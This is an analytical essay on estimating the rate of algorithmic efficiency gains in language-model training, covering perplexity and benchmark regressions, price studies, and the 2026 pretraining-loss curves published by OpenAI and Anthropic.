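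Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if a company updates its reference design often. In an invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company instead used 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, matching the resulting model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The two gains differ moderately because compute only tripled between the measurements.

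The exponent example from the start of this section shows why the interval matters. If compute grows fourfold a year, the new design's advantage grows by 9% in three months, 41% in a year and 45-fold in eleven years. A company that makes the new design its reference after three months counts only the 9% growth, while a comparison that keeps the old design as its reference for eleven years counts the full 45-fold growth.

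Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress. Even if the guess is right, the published regression is still distorted, because it fits one set of exponents to models from 2012 to 2023. Shorter windows would reduce the distortion, but the dataset is too small to estimate a separate rate for every year or two. Developers also seldom train their best new design at the old size and release the result, so there is little published data on how new methods perform on the previous year's budget. The companies can run that comparison themselves, and Davidson urges them to publish the data.

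## What do regressions on benchmark scores find?

Since 2023, researchers outside the leading companies have mostly had to use the benchmark scores those companies publish. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Companies that sell access to a model seldom release the token probabilities needed to calculate its loss. Benchmark scores also avoid the tokenizer problem, because an answer is right or wrong however the text is split, and they measure something closer to what people use the models for.

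### What changes when scores replace perplexity

A model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Near either limit, a large increase in compute hardly changes the score. Researchers usually rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero, then convert each rescaled score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). On this scale, going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, more than the 0.41 added by going from 50% to 60%. They then assume that log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This assumption replaces the Chinchilla law.

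A score also reflects everything that went into the finished system, including post-training and any reasoning before the answer. Most compute estimates cover little beyond pretraining, so improvements from these other sources look like gains in pretraining efficiency. In its February 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI puts one such gain, from early reasoning models, at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

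Distillation causes a similar problem, because the usual compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its larger teacher model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This was possible only because the teacher had already been trained. Distilled models are difficult to exclude because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

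Training compute now often has to be estimated, because leading companies no longer publish parameter and token counts for their best models. Outside estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of 20.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability q, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and fitted

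score = σ(a(q − d))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

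The fit uses neither dates nor compute. These enter in a second step, in which capability depends on training compute C and software quality m:

q = k ln C + m

If m rises by Δm in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δm/k). Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the slope k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share methods and data. They estimated it outside the main regression, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did for time horizons, which avoids the collinearity between date and compute. But the estimate depends on only twelve models, four from each family.

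The average k was 0.168, and m rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models that were not distilled. These figures imply a sixfold efficiency gain each year. Other ways of estimating k gave very different answers:

| Source of the slope | k | Yearly rise in m | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
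| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| First Llama family | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |
| Regression on compute and date together | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20 times | 7 to 40 |

(The last k follows from the published gain and the yearly rise in m.)

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the slope k. The earlier formula for efficiency growth, s/b − g, closely reproduces every row if k replaces b, the total trend s is 0.55, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The steepest slope is less than twice the shallowest, but the estimated yearly gain falls from 20-fold at the shallowest to 2.7-fold at the steepest. Benchmark regressions therefore share the main weakness of the perplexity regression.

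The rate in the first row is probably too low, because fitting a slope without accounting for date attributes some of the improvement from better methods to compute. The last row has the collinearity problem, and errors in recorded compute would push its rate up. Gains of 6 and 20 times a year correspond to doubling times of 4.6 and 2.8 months, though Ho, Denain and colleagues consider their various results broadly similar. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope, which they cannot explain. Without that family, the average k would be 0.19 and the yearly gain about fourfold.

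Leaving out distilled models made little difference. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included them and added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the central estimate was fivefold. Deliberate preparation for well-known tests also seems to have had a small effect. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies advertise than on ones they don't. That gap is about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily be due to chance.

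The assumption of a steady trend is harder to defend. A test for changes in the trend found that capability growth almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The same test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this result is weak evidence on its own. But reasoning models appeared soon afterwards, and they do better partly by using more computation per answer, which C does not include. The formula also assumes that k never changes, and the data were too sparse to test whether gains depend on scale.

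Epoch AI still updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026. A new efficiency estimate would need such models' training compute as well as their scores. As of that month, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no estimate of the rate later than the February newsletter. The newsletter gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting post-training compute as well. This guess is a judgement based on existing studies, including two that the newsletter's writer led, so it adds little independent evidence. The newsletter also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but scored much higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test. That comparison suggests a gain of only two to five times a year.

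### Date effects and developer effects

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, keeps compute and date in one regression but adds a constant for each developer. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The formula is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

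where δ depends on which of three release periods a model belongs to, ν depends on its developer, and ε is what remains. Tenfold more compute raises the log-odds by β, so a period effect of δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). For the last period compared with the first, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789, which gives a gain of 7.5 times.

The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5 times a year. Mertens and colleagues give no confidence interval for this rate. If errors in the two coefficients are unrelated, applying Fieller's theorem to the published standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 13 times a year. The true interval is probably wider, because collinearity usually gives the two errors opposite signs.

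A constant yearly rate is a poor summary of these estimates, because the middle period's effect is 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's. Taken literally, this means all the shared progress happened between the first two periods and none after mid-2024, though the standard errors are too large to establish that progress stopped.

The published coefficients also give very different gains for different groups of models:

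| Models | Number | Effect of tenfold compute, β | Last-period effect, δ | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 times |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2 times |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7 times |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 times |

The period effects in the second and third rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 51-fold gain comes partly from a shallow compute slope, which could result from inaccurate compute figures, because the larger models include the proprietary ones whose compute is least certain.

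The sample is also less varied than one would expect from 809 models, because most are fine-tuned versions of other models. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 211 base models account for 770 entries. A fine-tuned version is recorded with the original model's compute but its own release date. If someone improves an old model with a little extra training, the result therefore appears in the regression as a newer model that did better with the same compute.

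A developer effect is the average difference in benchmark scores between one developer's models and those of small developers, after allowing for compute and release period. The largest effects, for Microsoft and Nvidia, are each equivalent to using about 60 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's is equivalent to using 2.3 times as much. Mertens and colleagues interpret these effects as the result of proprietary techniques. But the effects reflect anything that consistently raises or lowers a developer's scores, such as distillation from models whose compute is not counted, heavy use of synthetic text, training aimed at questions like the benchmark's, and systematic errors in estimated compute. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, are well known for their synthetic training text.

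These constants only partly address Whitfill's objection about differences between developers. Of the 809 models, 687 come from outside the ten named developers and share three constants, one each for developers that typically train small, medium and large models. The regression doesn't control for differences between developers in the same group.

Developer effects also make the date effect measure the average improvement within developers or groups. If a more efficient company enters the market late, its advantage goes into its own constant, although the industry as a whole has become more efficient. If an existing company improves faster than the others, the excess goes into ε, the variation left after the regression allows for developer, period and compute. Based on that remaining variation, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the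 10th.

The study tested whether the compute slope changed over time, which could have revealed gains that depend on scale. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the standard error of the change was 0.19, so the data are consistent with either no change or a substantial one.

### The frontier and the cheapest model

Some of these studies reach different results because they measure different things. MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires estimating a counterfactual, such as how much compute 2023 methods would have needed to match a 2025 model. Catch-up is the rate at which the minimum compute needed to reach an existing level of performance falls. Anyone who knows how much compute the models used can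 observe it directly. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers know that the level is attainable, and can learn from published methods or train on an existing model's outputs.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The log-odds rose by 2.5. In their regression, more compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3, while GPT-4.5 doing worse than expected for its compute subtracted 1.3. They conclude that scale can account for the whole improvement.

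This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, estimated in the study at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post uses about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would account for 1.9 of the 2.5, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent underperformance would disappear. Compute would still be the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues reach the same broad conclusion after removing the models with the least reliable estimates.

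The catch-up estimate uses the smallest model that scores at least 15% after correction for guessing. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of this fall comes from Nvidia's larger developer constant, which the formula treats as a permanent difference between the companies, not as progress over time. Minitron is also a cut-down and distilled version of a larger Nvidia model. Its recorded compute is only enough to train a model of its size on about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently leaves out the original model's training. Including small developers raises the fall to almost 8,000-fold, which shows how much a single exceptional model can change the estimate.

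MIRI measures catch-up by tracking the compute needed to reach fixed benchmark scores, rather than with a regression on compute. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. At every fifth point on the index, it fits a line through the models that each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or 57-fold using a weighted average. The post's overall estimate for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

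This method avoids the collinearity problem but depends heavily on a few models. The rates at different score levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest rate came from models scoring at least 45, over a period of less than seven months. Removing that level lowers the weighted average from 57x to 25x a year. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 had reached the level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but the post omits it because it lacks a good compute estimate. Including o1 would make the fall in required compute less steep.

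MIRI responds to such concerns by removing models one at a time. The fall remains steep for most levels. Dropping both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the weighted average only to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so the median looks much more robust than the headline figure. Errors in compute are a more serious threat, because a search for the model that used the least compute tends to select models whose compute is understated. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because a couple of entries were wrong.

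Ho, Denain and colleagues tried nearly the same method as a check and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide. By their own slope estimate, a model at the top of a band needs about six times as much compute as one at the bottom, so a small difference in capability within a band could look like a large gain in efficiency. They trust these results less than their main estimate. MIRI objects that the main estimate's slope is based on only twelve models, and that excluding distilled models makes no sense when measuring catch-up, since later developers can learn from earlier models. Both points are fair, but a rate that includes distillation can't be used to estimate how quickly a company could improve the best model in the world, because there is no better model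 to learn from.

### Falling prices

The price of using a model is easier to find than its training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token on the market. They then regressed the logarithm of this cost on the date and the model's score in log-odds. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

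The main fits include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these models, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mathematics test. The software result was 4.7-fold, but its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it is consistent with no change in cost.

To isolate technical progress, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues kept only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should hold prices close to cost. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly fall in hardware costs. This left a yearly fall of 3.2-fold for GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold for the mathematics test (1.4 to 7.9). They took hardware costs to fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the Epoch AI source they cite reports a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would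 raise the GPQA result to 3.5.

The choice of models affects the estimate more than this correction does. When all open-weight models are included, the hardware-adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which means costs rose slightly. Keeping only models that improve on earlier ones is reasonable for a buyer who wants the best deal, but it guarantees that later models in the sample are cheaper or better. The threefold figure therefore describes the best offers on the market rather than the typical model.

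*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found a much faster fall in the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Over about three years, that price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond dropped from $0.30 to $0.0004 a question in under 18 months.

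This pattern explains part of the gap between the studies, because an average depends on how recently models first reached the performance levels it includes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues likewise found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The 13-fold figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition forces the price down. A reader commented on their article that investors may be subsidising users, in which case prices could fall faster than costs.

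An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Prices per token can be misleading because reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer. According to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, the cost of running the best available model has instead risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

### Similar numbers, different quantities

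The perplexity regression's central estimate and the hardware-adjusted price estimate are both a threefold gain per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats them as agreeing and combines them, giving the price estimate half the total weight. But the regression concerns the operations needed to train a model, while the price estimate concerns the cost of using it, and the two can move in opposite directions.

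According to the corrected Chinchilla law, a developer who wants to match Chinchilla's loss with half as many parameters needs about 2.6 times as much text, and therefore 30% more training compute. The smaller model then uses half as many operations to produce each token. A study of prices would show a twofold gain in efficiency and a study of training compute would show a 23% drop, although nobody had found a better method.

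MIRI gives a real example of the reverse. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per token.

The two rates should differ even if developers kept the ratio of parameters to data fixed. Under the Chinchilla ratio, model size grows with the square root of training compute, so if the training compute needed for a given score fell ninefold, operations per token would fall only threefold. If answers stayed the same length, a threefold yearly fall in price would therefore correspond to a ninefold yearly fall in training compute, and estimates of threefold for both would be inconsistent.

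*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known figures. The perplexity regression implies a halving time of 8 months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, implies 6 months, and the price study implies 7.5 months. Byrnes attributes the fall in prices mostly to distillation, in which small models learn from ever better large ones. This is plausible, but Byrnes does not measure distillation's share.

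The fall in training costs measured in dollars can also match the perplexity estimate by coincidence. Byrnes reports that nanochat, a small open-source training project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost halved every nine months, which is close to the perplexity estimate. But Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better use of the hardware for a factor of 2.5. Neither reduces the number of operations needed for training, and the remaining 40-fold gain implies a halving time of about 16 months.

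Price studies can still show whether capabilities are getting cheaper to use. To corroborate an estimate of training efficiency, they would need to account for model size, answer length, profit margins and the compute used by any teacher model. The rates below are yearly efficiency gains or price falls, and their intervals differ in type as well as width.

| Study | What it estimates | Data | Period | Yearly rate | Interval or range |
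|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given perplexity | 231 models, three test texts | 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.4 to 130 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Training compute for a given capability, frontier models | 179 models on 38 benchmarks; slope from 12 models | Up to 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, date and compute together | Training compute for a given capability | Models with known compute | Up to 2025 | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
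| Mertens and colleagues | Shared gain at fixed compute, after developer effects | 809 models, MMLU-Pro | October 2022 to March 2025 | About 3.5 times | About 2 to 13 (95%, calculated here from published errors) |
| MIRI | Least training compute to reach a given index score | Up to 80 models | March 2023 to September 2025 | 16 times (median) or 57 times (weighted) | 2 to 200 (80%, a judgement centred on 20) |
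| Epoch AI | All training compute for a given capability | Judgement from existing studies | As of February 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Cost of a given GPQA Diamond score, open-weight models, hardware gains removed | 35 price records | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price for a given score, hardware gains included | Five benchmarks | About three years to 2026 | 13 times | 4.7 to 75 (from older to newly reached levels) |

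## What can one laboratory's losses on a fixed text show?

A company that has kept its old models can score all of them on the same text, which outside researchers cannot do for most commercial systems. OpenAI published a series of such scores on November 22, 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development, although the losses give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

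### Thirteen models and one codebase

The series gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but had no post-training. Log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company leaves this code out of its training text to prevent contamination.

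*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Later models have gone below 0.8, and Pachocki links a model at about 0.76 to OpenAI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics. The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.5 to 2.1.

The decline was uneven. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss than either, about the same as that of GPT-5.5 a year later. Sustained improvement began with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

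### How firm is the sevenfold acceleration?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that appears on OpenAI's chart.

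At most eight of the 13 models determine the steeper line, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came out before the break. They cover only about nine months, in which the fitted loss falls by 0.12. Some may also share a pretraining run, in which case they are not independent evidence.

OpenAI's chart places models by release or evaluation date, but a company may wait weeks or months after pretraining before it releases a model. If that wait shrank by two months during 2026, the fall of 0.12 would actually have taken 11 months, and the yearly rate would be 0.13. A two-month error would hardly change a trend measured over three years.

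The earlier line poorly describes the losses before the break. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 in only the few months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After that, the losses were closer to a plateau, except for GPT-4.5, which was well below it.

The early slope is so small that slight changes in it greatly change the ratio between the two slopes. With the later slope held at 0.156, an early slope of 0.016 would give a ratio of about ten, and one of 0.039 would give four. METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The evidence that the loss fell faster in 2026 is good, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "seven times".

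### What a fixed text repairs

The series avoids several problems of the perplexity regression. One company scored every model on the same files, so differences in text preparation and benchmark choice cannot produce a trend. All the models come from one developer, so lasting differences between developers cannot bias the comparison. The scores also exclude the effects of post-training and of reasoning before an answer, which are hard to separate from pretraining in benchmark regressions.

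OpenAI's test set is small, as Pachocki acknowledges. An unusually difficult file raises every model's loss, so the small size is less of a problem for comparing models than it might seem, but it does make the result more specific to the kind of code in the sample.

Tokenizers could still distort the series. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the chart may not correct for the switch from the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which has about 100,000 entries, to GPT-4o's, which has about 200,000. If the published losses are per token and not in bits per byte, the newer models look worse because their tokenizer splits the same text into fewer tokens.

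If the newer tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on this code, multiplying the later models' losses by 0.95 would put them on the old scale. This would lower a loss of 0.90 by 0.045, which equals two years of the slow trend. Spreading that correction over the whole period before the break would raise the early slope from 0.022 to about 0.036 a year, and the acceleration would be about fourfold. A tokenizer change in 2023 or 2024 could therefore explain part of the plateau, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

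### One loss trend, many efficiency rates

The most important information missing from the series is training compute. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much came from better methods or from training text that more closely resembles the test text.

Efficiency grows at s/b − g, where s is the yearly fall in log loss, b is the compute slope and g is the growth rate of compute. At a loss of 0.85, a fall of 0.156 a year gives s = 0.156/0.85, or about 0.18. Nobody outside OpenAI knows b or g for these models. The table shows the yearly efficiency gain for some possible values:

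| Yearly growth in training compute | b = 0.04 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 times | 39 times | 21 times |
| 5 times | 20 times | 7.9 times | 4.3 times |
| 10 times | 9.8 times | 3.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 times | 4.9 times | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |

Every entry fits the published losses equally well. The doubling time ranges from less than two months in the top left corner to about 11 years in the bottom right. Twentyfold yearly growth would be unusual over the long run but is quite possible over nine months if a company had put off its larger runs.

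The slopes in the table are guesses. The corrected Chinchilla law gives a slope b of about 0.056 for ordinary text, but code has a different irreducible loss. As a model's loss approaches the irreducible loss, further compute lowers the total loss by a smaller percentage, so b shrinks. A given fall in loss then represents a larger gain in effective compute than it would have earlier in the series.

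Before the break, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. By the same calculation, with b = 0.05 and a loss of about 0.9, effective compute grew only 1.6-fold a year. If physical compute had grown fivefold a year, efficiency would have dropped by two-thirds every year, which is not credible. Either OpenAI increased the compute behind its released base models much more slowly than that, or the slope for this code is far shallower than 0.05, or a change of tokenizer hid some of the improvement.

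A company can also use better methods to save money instead of lowering its models' loss, so a flat stretch in the series is not evidence that efficiency stopped improving. If GPT-5.2 needed a tenth of GPT-4's training compute to reach a similar loss, for example, efficiency would have doubled about every ten months between the two releases, even though the loss barely changed.

### Larger runs, stored-up methods or more code?

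The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that mostly public information can explain the break, and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its report. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research in a model internally named Spud, which appeared around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then quickly scale up its runs because its compute supply had kept growing.

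The timing is consistent with this account. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a larger run or two. But a real acceleration in research would also fit these dates, and gw presents the account only as the explanation that alternatives must improve on.

If gw is right, the steep line mixes growth in compute with methods that researchers had developed much earlier, and neither slope measures the pace of discovery. An average over the whole period is more informative. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, a drop of 0.18 in its natural log, which is equivalent to a 37-fold increase in effective compute at a slope of 0.05. This is small for more than three years, since fivefold yearly growth in physical compute alone would have exceeded 100-fold. Like the plateau,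 it suggests either slow growth in compute or a slope below 0.05, and the losses alone cannot distinguish the two.

Changes in training data are harder to rule out. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on a codebase without an equal improvement on other text. Adding Wikipedia articles to the training text has a similar effect on WikiText scores.

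In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov offers some evidence against this objection. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, correcting for tokenizers. All the test text was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and Ivanov concludes that the choice of code matters little.

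The correlation between code loss and web loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because these models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Larger models predict almost any text better, so the two losses would correlate strongly even if newer models had improved more on code than on web text. A more direct test would be to check whether the gap between the two losses changed with release date among models of similar size.

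OpenAI's own codebase could also favour newer models in ways that tests of open-weight models on public text would not reveal. Recent code uses recent libraries and conventions that were absent from older models' training data. And if OpenAI's engineers wrote some of the sample with the help of its models, later models trained on similar output might predict that code unusually well.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of openly published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss on one fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different text. Newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and newer designs and training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. They expect data quality to matter less for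 large models, so the proportions may not apply to OpenAI's. But if data can contribute this much, a developer's choice of training text could substantially change a loss series.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in capability

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan responded with a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling-law paper. The companies used different test texts, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable, but the shapes are informative. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

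This comparison gives some support to gw's account. If the whole industry had suddenly found much better methods, both curves should have bent sharply. Instead, the curve bent sharply for the company that had stalled and only slightly for the other, which looks more like the stalled company catching up. But the comparison covers only two companies, measured on different texts, so a smaller acceleration common to both is still possible.

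Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objections are to using it as a measure of overall capability, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability while barely changing loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

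Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of this effect. Among the 19 open-weight models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress came without any fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to the leading companies.

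For an estimate of pretraining efficiency, leaving out reinforcement learning is an advantage, since much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from that stage.

A bigger problem for the loss series is that capability did not speed up with it. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. In a December 5 note, three METR researchers offer a possible explanation. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in long reasoning. Progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while loss was flat, and pretraining could have driven the gains later. The mismatch would also be expected if part of the fall in loss were specific to OpenAI's code, and both explanations could be partly right.

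Companies could also deliberately make their losses misleading if anything depended on them. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. There is little reason to suspect such manipulation in already published models, whose developers had no limit to stay under, but it could make later figures less useful for measuring efficiency.

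### The data that would settle the rate

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of date. That plot would give g, the growth in compute, and rule out most rows of the table above. Estimating b would still require several runs of different sizes with the same methods and data.

Large developers routinely make such runs before they commit to a large model. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains inside AI companies come from comparing new models with the scaling curve for the previous year's methods. Outsiders would learn more about the rate of efficiency gains from published curves for even two generations of models, with losses on both code and ordinary text, than from many more points on the existing chart.
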